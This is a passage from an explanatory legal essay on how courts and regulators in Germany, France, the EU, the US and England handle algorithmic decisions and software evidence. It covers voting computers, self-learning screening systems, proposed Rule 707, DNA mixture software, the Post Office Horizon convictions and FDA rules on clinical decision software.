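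A federal institute had tested the machines, and supporters said that they gave faster results, saved money and nearly eliminated accidental invalid votes. The objection did not require proof that any machine had miscounted. The court reasoned that an election hands the people's power to a parliament, so the people must be able to check that this was done properly. Each citizen must therefore be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

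Falsifying a paper election requires tampering with ballots, at a high risk of discovery. With voting computers, one altered program can change every vote on every machine that runs it. If 600 people use a machine and its software moves 30 votes from one party to another, polling staff who compare the number of votes with the number of voters will still find 600 of each. A recount reads the same memory and repeats the error. Seeing her choice on the display doesn't prove to a voter that the machine stored it.

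The court did not accept expert tests, seals and criminal penalties as substitutes for a check by citizens. The interior ministry had kept the test reports from the public to protect Nedap's business secrets, but the court thought that even publishing the reports and the source code would add little, because only specialists could assess them and the tests take place long before the vote. Vote counting is one of the simplest calculations a computer can do, so the method was easy to understand, but voters couldn't see whether the machine had followed it.

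The ruling allowed voting computers if there was also a record that people could count. A machine could print each vote for the voter to check before the paper went into a box, or a scanner could read ballots that voters had marked by hand. Either would keep most of the machines' advantages. Speed alone did not justify giving up public checking, because the constitution doesn't require a result on election night and counting paper ballots usually gives a provisional one within hours.

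The court did not order a new vote. The rules allowed voting machines through the 2005 election, and the judgment does not ban voting computers in principle, according to *Voting machines*, a page by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the official who runs federal elections. The Dutch government had already suspended its machines after hackers tampered with similar ones in 2006 (EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*).

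Elections need an unusually strict standard because the ballot is secret. A customer can prove that a bank has the wrong figure for her debts, but a voter can't prove later how she voted. Mistakes therefore have to be found during the count or in a recount of records that the voters themselves have checked.

### The French limit on self-learning

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, to strike down this provision. They argued that some algorithms can revise their own rules, so an authority using one would not know which rules it had applied to a person and could not publish them in advance.

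The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law, subject to conditions. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't describe them without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone. Houston's teacher scores would have failed this condition. The person must be able to appeal, and the authority must then reconsider without relying exclusively on the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

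The Council also ruled that an authority must control an algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. It therefore may not base a decision solely on self-learning algorithms that can revise the rules they apply ("susceptibles de réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent") without the authority's control and validation.

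These words allow a learning algorithm as long as a person approves what it learns. A benefits office could let software regularly propose new rules and have an official approve them without reading them. But the office would still have to explain to a claimant in detail how the rules had applied to her, and an official who had never read them could not do that. The duty to explain therefore protects claimants better than the requirement of approval does.

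The limit also applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so a self-learning system may still advise an official, who adds very little if they always follow the advice. EU law is stricter on a similar problem. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The French limit remains part of the Conseil constitutionnel's case law, and the Conseil listed the 2018 decision among its precedents on algorithms when it considered another law in 2023.

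### Screening airline passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking details to a police unit in each country, including how passengers paid, where they sit and how much luggage they have. The unit's software compares these details with lists of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The criteria might, for example, select passengers who fly on a common drug-smuggling route, book at the last moment and pay in cash.

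Most of the people the software picks out are innocent. Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, says that five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 were wrong. He was one of the judges who ruled on the directive after a Belgian human rights group challenged it. A high share of wrong matches is hard to avoid when the software is looking for something very rare. Suppose 100 out of a million passengers are serious criminals and the criteria catch 90 of them. If the criteria also match 450 of the other 999,900 passengers, which is fewer than one in 2,000, then 450 of the 540 matches are wrong, or five out of six.

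In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union kept the Passenger Name Record Directive in force but restricted how authorities may use it. The court held in paragraph 194 that the word "pre-determined" in the directive rules out "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment, in particular its criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review".

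In an invented example, software gives passengers two points for booking late and three for paying in cash, and reports anyone with five. In January, it reports a woman who did both. By June, it has cut the points for late booking to one, so she would score four. An official who looks into her complaint in June can't reproduce the January result unless someone kept that version of the software. Keeping every version would solve this problem, but it would not ensure that anyone had approved the January points before the software used them.

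Paragraph 195 adds the problem of opacity. A member of the unit must review every match, and other authorities must give the result of this review priority over the computer's. If the reviewer knows that the software matched a passenger for paying in cash, she can look for an innocent reason. With an opaque system, she might be unable to find out why the software picked the passenger. The court feared that this would make the review pointless. It might also deprive passengers of the effective remedy in court that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, especially if they wanted to show that the match was discriminatory.

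Later paragraphs set out what a passenger needs for such a remedy. Officials don't have to show her the criteria at first, but she must be able to understand enough about how they work to decide whether to go to court. The judges must then be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. She must be able to do the same, unless this would threaten state security.

Authorities may still change the criteria, and the court requires them to review them regularly, using their experience to reduce the number of wrong matches. But people must make the changes, which takes time. If smugglers change their route, a self-learning system might adjust after a few seizures, while fixed criteria stay out of date until the next review.

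Passengers may not get fairer criteria in return. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), Janneke Gerards points out that officials also think in stereotypes, and that human profiling may not produce fewer wrong matches. She has more confidence in the court's other safeguards, such as good records and access for judges.

### Does the ruling ban all machine learning?

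Scholars disagree about how much paragraphs 194 and 195 forbid. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls them a "de facto ban" on machine learning to the extent that it doesn't guarantee passengers an effective remedy. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads them more narrowly, as the court's objection to systems that change their criteria without human review or are too opaque for a passenger to challenge. He warns that security agencies might avoid the ban if they "just use the right AI systems".

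On the narrow reading, the court forbids a program that adjusts its own points after every luggage search. The court allows a short list of rules that a computer has found in old smuggling cases, if officials read, correct and approve the list before use. Angelino and colleagues used machine learning to produce such lists for predicting reoffending. On the widest reading, the court forbids both the program and the list, because both involve machine learning.

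The narrow reading fits the text better. The court qualified the words "machine learning" by describing systems that can change without human review. When officials approve a fixed list, they have determined its criteria in advance.

Kuşkonmaz replies that agencies will struggle to find a suitable AI system. She argues that even if people choose the facts a model may use, the rules it learns are not automatically pre-determined. She also doubts that an interpretable model can generally find unknown patterns in such varied data. If she is right, few useful systems would pass even the narrow test, so the two readings will often lead to the same result. But the reoffending studies showed that a simple model sometimes does as well as a complex one, and an agency can't know whether one will without trying it.

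An agency may also deny that its system is AI. According to Kuşkonmaz, researchers asked for details of the risk indicators in the EU's planned system for approving visitors who don't need visas. Frontex, which helps guard the EU's borders, was the only EU agency to reply, and it denied that the system counted as AI. The denial may be correct, but outsiders can't tell which of the court's limits apply to a system without knowing how it works.

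### Police data analysis in Germany

Police in Hesse search their records thousands of times a year with hessenDATA, a platform that links previously separate databases. Hamburg had a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both states' laws in February 2023. The court found both unconstitutional because they let police analyse almost any data by any method, without an identifiable danger (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). Their wording allowed self-learning software to rate how dangerous a person was. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, although software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

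The full judgment, Federal Constitutional Court (2023), cites the CJEU's paragraph 195 and warns that the results of self-learning systems can become increasingly hard to check. It still allows police to use them if special procedural safeguards make up for the reduced scrutiny. But if a state wants its police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty, its law must restrict the methods and explicitly rule out self-learning systems. A promise by the police to configure the software cautiously is not enough.

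The German rule therefore depends partly on what the police are trying to prevent, while the French rule depends on whether an algorithm decides alone. The German approach makes sense if the main concern is how far the state intrudes into people's lives, because a serious threat can justify a greater intrusion. It is less satisfying for someone the software wrongly singles out, because an opaque result is just as hard to challenge when the threat is serious.

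Someone whose data the police have analysed will probably never challenge this in court, because people usually don't know it has happened. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore required authorities to document and publish the more detailed rules they set for such analysis, so that data protection officers can check how the police use it.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own under strict conditions until the end of September 2023, and it amended the law that June. The law professor Singelnstein filed a new constitutional complaint against the amended version on behalf of a group of complainants. After a further amendment, Hesse's Green Party also challenged the law before the state's constitutional court (Kalscheuer and Harding 2025, in *Normenkontrollantrag*).

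In a 2026 paper on Hesse's law, the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club argues that terms such as "automated data analysis" are still so vague that they could cover anything from a simple query to an opaque self-learning system. It also says that today's language models can't meet the requirements for such software, because they make too many errors and nobody can reliably reproduce or trace their results. But a ban on self-learning alone would not exclude language models, because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them.

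### Locked but unexplained

The same objection applies to any neural network. An agency can train one on old cases, approve it and then lock it so that it stops changing its own rules, as developers of medical software often do. A reviewer still can't say why it matched a particular passenger. Whether a system changes by itself and whether people can follow it are separate questions, as four possible screening systems show.

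| Screening system | Does it change without approval? | Can a reviewer follow a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of points | No | Yes |
| List that resets its own points every night | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps the old versions |
| Locked neural network | No | No |
| Network that retrains itself every night | Yes | No |

A rule against self-learning excludes the second and fourth systems, so it forbids a list of points that anyone could read but still permits an incomprehensible network.

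Locking the network still lets the agency measure how often it is wrong before using it, and lets an auditor test the same version for bias, as Braun and colleagues did with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. A judge can also have the match run again. But a passenger who learns that five out of six matches are wrong still doesn't know whether hers is one of them, and the network gives her no reason she could disprove.

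The French decision deals with this best, because its duty to explain covers every algorithm that makes decisions alone, whether or not it learns. An authority that can't explain its locked network in detail is not allowed to use it to make decisions alone.

The CJEU's position is less certain. Thönnes noticed that the judgment doesn't make clear whether a system is forbidden only if it both changes by itself and is opaque, or whether either is enough. He thought in 2022 that this made little practical difference, but the answer determines whether an agency may use a locked network. Paragraph 195 refers back to self-learning systems, which favours the agency. But a passenger and her judge need to understand a match just as much when the network is locked, and the later paragraphs on legal remedies apply to all pre-determined criteria. A court that took those paragraphs seriously would probably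 reject a locked network that nobody could explain.

The German judges raised the same problem in 2023, writing that even rigidly programmed software can be "largely beyond scrutiny for users and affected persons alike". They said that lawmakers who allow intrusive analysis must provide protection against this, but they did not say that the software must be simple enough to follow.

A simple, locked system may still give a person nothing to challenge. Biltgen describes a 2006 case in which Spain had turned away two Algerians, both married to Spanish citizens, because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared European database. The rule was only to check whether a name was on the list, and the alerts gave no reasons, so the Spanish officials did not know what the two were supposed to have done. The CJEU ruled that Spain should have found out whether they were a genuine and serious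 threat before refusing them entry.

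## Machine-generated evidence in court

The European judges wanted people to be able to understand a system. An American judge deciding whether a jury may see a machine's output cares more about whether the machine is reliable. The party offering the output can try to prove the machine's reliability by explaining how it works or by showing that it is rarely wrong.

Courts test human witnesses mainly through cross-examination. The other side's lawyer questions the witness in front of the jury about how well she could see, what she has left out and why her story changed. Experts face a further test, because jurors can't easily judge a toxicologist's methods. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must first convince the judge that her testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those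 methods reliably to the case.

When an expert witness such as a toxicologist uses software, Rule 702 covers the software too. The problem arises when no expert presents the output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who reports a facial recognition match but merely "pressed the button". A lawyer can ask him which photograph he used, but he doesn't know why the software matched it to the defendant. A party may also be able to submit the output with a written certificate and no witness. The court would still need some evidence that the process gives accurate results, but much less than Rule 702 requires.

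The rule against hearsay does not clearly help either. It generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said as proof that it is true. The usual remedy is to cross-examine that person in court, which is impossible with software. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would extend the rule to AI anyway. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that no rule now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under his proposal, courts would exclude such statements unless they fitted an exception. But many existing exceptions rest on ideas about when people tend to be truthful, and courts would have to work out what those ideas mean for a program.

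### Two drafts of Rule 707

In August 2025, the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* quotes the opening of the text, which covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had given it. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions, but the output of simple scientific instruments was exempt.

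The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026). Many people disliked the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers any computer printout. The American Bar Association thought the existing rules on experts were enough (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). But the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposed rule because AI output often does the job of expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

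Another objection was to borrowing the conditions from Rule 702. One witness complained, in testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for a January hearing, that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for models and algorithms. Separate conditions would also have a drawback, since the same software would face one test when an expert testified and another when none did.

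The sharpest dispute was over whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it. The Washington Legal Foundation feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Others thought good, unbiased tests of a system could be enough.

In May 2026 the committee preferred a new draft that leaned towards the stricter side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The judge could rely on other proof only in "exceptional circumstances". The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance. The rule would cover "artificial intelligence" rather than all machine-generated evidence.

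The new definition covers any machine-based system, however simple, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. Allegheny County's weighted sum would probably count, and the three-rule list for predicting reoffending might too. An expert would still have much less to explain about a simple model. The rule would not help someone in Eric Loomis's position, because the federal evidence rules don't apply at sentencing.

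In May, the committee recommended no action on Rule 707. The new draft would have needed another round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from technologists first. Any version was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, described the purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a separate rule on deepfakes were needed at all. The opening discussion, on deepfakes, got the attention. OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the committee that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Yet only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake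 (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026).

Rule 707 is still a draft and may never be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rulemaking project.

### Explaining a system or testing it

Under the note attached to the May draft, if a system is a black box, meaning nobody can explain how it reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not proved it reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing that it has a low error rate, for example through validation studies, which test how often a system is right on cases like those it will be used for.

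A black box can therefore get into court, though it starts at a disadvantage. The note lists what a judge should normally look at:

- whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent can get access, for instance through research licences
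- whether the opponent has been told as much about how it works as a human expert would have to disclose.

Several of these favour a locked model, because the opponent can ask to test the exact version that produced the evidence.

The draft sets no figure for a low error rate, and a system with a perfect test record may still make errors. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*. A system with 100 perfect results could therefore still be wrong about 3% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 perfect results to bring that limit down to 0.1%. If those 3,000 tests used sharp passport photographs, they would still give a judge little evidence about the reliability of a match from a dark security video.

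The jury may also never see the expert cross-examined. She has to satisfy the judge, but the party could then show the jury the output without calling her to testify. The opponent might bring his own expert or show that the system's outputs were inconsistent, and the note suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. If the model is interpretable, the opponent can also correct a wrong input in front of the jury and show them the new result.

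### How DNA software weighs a mixture

Courts have argued about these questions for years over software that interprets DNA mixtures. The models range from those an analyst can work through on paper to those that need a computer to try hundreds of thousands of possibilities.

A laboratory typically examines about 20 places on the genome. A person has two variants at each place, one from each parent, and analysts label them with numbers such as 16 and 17. An instrument shows a peak for each variant it detects, and more DNA gives a taller peak. If several people have handled a gun, their peaks overlap. When there is very little DNA, a variant can go undetected (drop-out), and stray DNA can add one that doesn't belong (drop-in).

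The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed / probability of the result if an unknown person did instead

Suppose a clean stain from one person has variants 16 and 17, and so does the suspect. If the stain is his, the probability of this result is 1. If 10% of the variants in the population are 16 and 20% are 17, an unrelated person has both with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, where the 2 is there because either parent could have supplied the 16. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25. If ten independent places each gave a ratio of 25, the combined ratio would be 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion.

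If 1,000 people could equally well have left the stain, the odds that it is his were 1 to 999 before the test. A ratio of 25 raises those odds to 25 to 999, a probability of about 2.4%, not to 25 to 1.

In a binary model, a variant is either present or absent, and a person either fits or doesn't. If the stain is weak and only variant 16 appears, a suspect with variants 16 and 17 doesn't fit. An analyst must rule him out or ignore this part of the genome.

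A semi-continuous model allows for drop-out. Let *d* be the chance that a variant goes undetected, and ignore drop-in. If the stain is the suspect's, his 16 appeared and his 17 didn't, which has probability *d*(1 − *d*). An unknown person could have two 16s (1% of people), at least one of which was detected, or one 16 and some other variant that dropped out (18% of people). So

LR = *d*(1 − *d*) / [0.01(1 − *d*²) + 0.18*d*(1 − *d*)]

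If *d* is 30%, the ratio is about 4.5 and counts against the suspect. If *d* is 1%, it is about 0.84 and slightly favours him. His lawyer's expert can work out these ratios with a calculator and ask the laboratory where it got its value of *d*.

A fully continuous model also uses the heights of the peaks. Suppose two people left DNA on a gun, and the peaks for variants 12 and 14 are five times as tall as those for 16 and 17. If these four make up 60% of the variants in the population, then 0.6² = 36% of people have two variants from among the four and could fit a model that ignores height. But the short peaks probably came from one person who left less DNA and has 16 and 17, a pair that only 4% of people have. The software tries combinations of people and amounts of DNA, predicts the peaks that each would produce, and gives more weight to combinations whose predicted peaks match the observed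 ones.

| Model | What it uses | What it can interpret | How an opponent can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Which variants appear | Strong DNA from one person, and some simple mixtures | By hand |
| Semi-continuous | Also the chances of drop-out and drop-in | Weaker DNA with variants missing | By hand for one person; with a second program for mixtures |
| Fully continuous | Also the heights of the peaks | Weak, complex mixtures, within tested limits | With access to the software, its settings and probably its code |

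The simpler methods can go badly wrong on a hard mixture. In 2013 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, sent the same DNA data to 108 laboratories. One mixture contained DNA from four people, and 74 of the laboratories included a suspect who wasn't one of the four. Few laboratories used continuous software at the time.

Giving up on difficult samples can also harm innocent people. Darryl Pinkins spent more than 24 years in prison in Indiana for a rape. He was released in 2016 after TrueAllele, a fully continuous program, separated the DNA in the evidence and found that none of it was his.

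### The right to read the code

In 2017, prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, linked him to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code to check whether the program worked as the company said.

Cybergenetics considered the code a trade secret. It offered to let the defence's expert read it under supervision, taking notes by hand, if the defence accepted liability of $1 million for any leak. At ten lines an hour, reading the roughly 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work. The company argued that the code was therefore useless to the defence, and that the program should be judged by testing it.

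In *State v. Pickett* in February 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered TrueAllele's developer to give the defence access to the software on reasonable terms that would protect the company's secrets. The prosecution could point to dozens of validation studies, but the judges were not satisfied with studies in which the developer's own people had played a large part. They left the trial court to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable, once the defence had been able to examine it.

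This went further than the Houston ruling on teacher scores, which let the software company keep its method secret even if the school district had to stop using it. Pickett's trial judge could also have excluded the evidence, but if the software was right, that would have deprived the jury of a useful fact.

The court had good reason to think code matters. In 2015, the makers of STRmix, another continuous program, found a coding error that affected results in 60 criminal cases in Queensland. New York City's laboratory had its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city to let a defence expert see the code. The expert found a function, not mentioned in the published account of the program, that discarded some of the data from the calculation. The laboratory maintained that it made little difference. Caproni now sits on the committee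 considering Rule 707.

FST was semi-continuous, so it was simpler than TrueAllele or STRmix. An expert could have worked through its published formula on a small example, but the program didn't quite follow that formula. EuroForMix is fully continuous, and anyone can download its code. A laboratory can therefore use the more capable kind of model without relying on secret code, although most defendants would still need an expert to understand it.

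### What reviewers found

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the evidence on both commercial programs. It found them reliable for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, provided there was enough DNA in total. It wanted people unconnected with the developers to do more testing outside that range.

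Bright and colleagues, who included STRmix's developers, responded in 2018 with results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. The ratios separated contributors from other people less well when there were more contributors or less DNA. This is expected of a sound method, and it is a useful warning about hard samples. But in a 2021 draft review, NIST concluded that laboratories had published too little of their data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were.

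Outsiders could use such data to test a program without reading its code. If the program calculates likelihood ratios correctly, their average over random people who did not contribute to a stain must be 1. At most one such person in 1,000 can then have a ratio of 1,000 or more, because otherwise the average would be too high. A laboratory can compare a stain with the profiles of 100,000 people who had nothing to do with it. If 500 of them have ratios above 1,000, instead of the expected 100 or fewer, something is wrong. The test can't directly confirm a ratio of 95 trillion, however, because that would require far more people than there are on Earth.

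DNA analysis programs that are accurate on average can still disagree about a single defendant. When Nick Hillary stood trial in New York State for killing a boy, prosecutors had a DNA mixture from under the victim's fingernails. TrueAllele produced no useful support for including Hillary, while STRmix produced a large likelihood ratio against him. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary. When two validated programs disagree about one person, which is an example of predictive multiplicity, the defence can cite the disagreement even if neither program can be explained to a jury.

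### England and the Post Office

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) confirms. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section because prosecutors found this requirement burdensome even for reliable machines.

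In the same year, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon.

Every subpostmaster understood Horizon's basic task, which was addition and subtraction. The errors were in the records it added up. In one fault, discovered in 2015, the screen froze while a branch was recording a cash delivery of £8,000, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be missing £24,000 that had never existed. Anyone who saw the duplicate entries could have corrected the total, but the legal presumption that computers work correctly let prosecutors rely on it without first proving that the entries were right.

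To rebut the presumption, subpostmasters accused of stealing money that was never missing had to find evidence of a fault in the computer system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that they were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the defendants didn't have it, so they had to look for the fault with less information than anyone else in the case.

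Seema Misra had a defence expert at her trial in 2010, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence and was cross-examined. The jury still convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021, and in 2024 a single Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions in England and Wales.

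Misra's case is a problem for the May draft of Rule 707, which relies heavily on an expert to explain the system. An expert who works for the supplier can explain it clearly and still leave out its faults. The draft's questions about records and independent access would have been more useful to her. But the rule might not have covered Horizon, which recorded transactions and didn't obviously make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

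The British government asked for views on changing the presumption in January 2025. The ministry, quoted in EMM Legal's *Hard Cases Make Bad Laws*, was reluctant simply to restore section 69 because the old wording could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby proposes reversing the presumption in a paper for the Bar Council, so that courts could exclude unreliable evidence more easily. He expects insurers to push manufacturers towards better software. The Probable Futures academics think both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for AI systems whose outputs are uncertain.

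Little had changed by March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence. Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that the government had treated the issue as "too hard to deal with" (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has promised to bring it to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*), but there is no new rule yet.

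The government's worry about text messages is easy to address. A court could keep presuming that a phone stored a message correctly, but require more evidence when software calculated the fact in dispute, such as a missing £24,000. The party relying on the calculation could then have to hand over the underlying entries and the log of known errors. Prosecutors would have extra work, but mostly in cases that depend on software.

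### Which tool does better in court?

When a stain is clean and comes from one person, a binary calculation and a continuous one should give almost the same ratio. The simpler binary calculation is then the better choice for both the prosecutor and the defendant. An expert can explain it in a few minutes, the defence can check it cheaply, and there is no secret code to argue about. The May draft would encourage this choice without requiring it, because an explanation is the normal way to get evidence admitted.

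With a weak mixture of three people's DNA, however, the simple model may exclude the right person, include the wrong one or force the laboratory to give no answer. If the continuous program has done well in independent tests on similar mixtures, there is a stronger case that it is reliable, and Rule 702 is meant to favour reliable methods. The draft is less clear, because its note would allow a validated black box but also says that an unexplained system fails "in most cases". A cautious judge could give those words more weight than the test results.

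The program loses this advantage outside its tested range. Results on three-person mixtures are weak evidence of how well it can interpret a mixture from five people who each left a trace on a door handle, and a simple model can't interpret that sample reliably either. It is then better to tell the jury nothing about who contributed, even though prosecutors will sometimes be unable to use a true match.

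Courts should not admit evidence from a simple tool just because the tool can be explained. Robodebt's rule could be explained in one sentence and Horizon's sums needed no explanation, yet both systems produced wrong figures. A judge applying Rule 702 properly would still ask whether averaging a year's income gives the right figure for a fortnight, or whether the Post Office branch's records were complete. A clear method makes these questions easier to ask, but somebody has to check the tool's results against what really happened.

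The two kinds of proof also put the costs on different people. A good validation study and a review of 170,000 lines of code are both expensive, but the study needs doing only once for each kind of sample, and every later defendant can use it. Without access to an earlier code review, each defendant's expert has to start again. Most people charged with a crime can't pay for such a review, so a simpler program that their lawyer's expert can check in an afternoon may be worth more to them than the right to inspect a complex one.

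## Medical software that a doctor can review, and software that decides alone

In court, a party can defend a machine's output by explaining how the machine works or by showing that it is rarely wrong. American makers of medical software have a similar choice. If a doctor can check the basis of a program's advice, the maker may be able to sell it without involving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Otherwise, the maker usually has to show the FDA that the program works.

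### Four conditions for avoiding regulation

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains how the agency reads it. Software escapes regulation as a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat, or patterns such as a day of continuous glucose readings.
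2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software when she decides about a patient.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the maker state what the software is for, which patients it is meant for and what information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. A doctor can then judge whether her patients resemble the ones in the data. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing or look wrong. The FDA wants this background even if the software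 is complex or proprietary, but it doesn't ask for the code or the weights.

A doctor also needs time to read all this, so the FDA treats software for urgent, critical decisions as failing the fourth condition. For example, a program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test can go unregulated, but the FDA will regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

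The agency's other reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her. The FDA believes that this gets worse when she is in a hurry. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency's only evidence is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. That is thin support for a claim about doctors in 2026, but the rule on urgent decisions can be justified without it, because a doctor with no time can't check a recommendation, whatever her biases. More practically, the law firm Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

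The January 2026 guidance did relax one rule. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a list of options, because the FDA treated a single answer as an instruction to the doctor. Developers had to think of alternatives even when only one treatment made sense. The FDA has kept its reading of the law, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms and past treatment. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

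### One product in two versions

One of the FDA's examples of regulated software is a program that analyzes a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The program doesn't analyze the mammogram itself, and the decision isn't urgent. It fails only the fourth condition, because the doctor can't see enough of the basis for the list. The maker could fix this without changing the model.

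| What the doctor sees | Regulated version | Exempt version |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No clear account of which facts the program used | Every fact it used, such as age and breast density, with missing ones marked |
| Training data | 100,000 cases from 10 clinics | Also the mix of clinics, breast density and ethnicity, and whether the test cases were separate |
| Recommendation | A list of options | The same list, with the facts that influenced it most |

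The right-hand column shows a hypothetical fix for the three faults the FDA finds. Both versions would give the same woman the same advice, so software qualifies for the exemption mostly through better labelling.

In the last row, the guidance slightly favors simpler models. With an additive model like the one for pneumonia patients, the maker can print the largest terms in the patient's score. With a neural network, the maker needs a post-hoc explanation, but the guidance doesn't require proof that the explanation matches the network's real calculation. A maker that already has a good neural network is therefore more likely to add an explanation than to replace the network.

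The exemption mostly affects what data the software can use and what it can do. A program that works from the radiologist's written findings can be exempt, but one that also analyzes the scan can't. To qualify, the maker gives up any information in the image that the radiologist didn't write down. This makes the system less capable and gives the doctor inputs she can understand, but the model that combines them may still be a black box.

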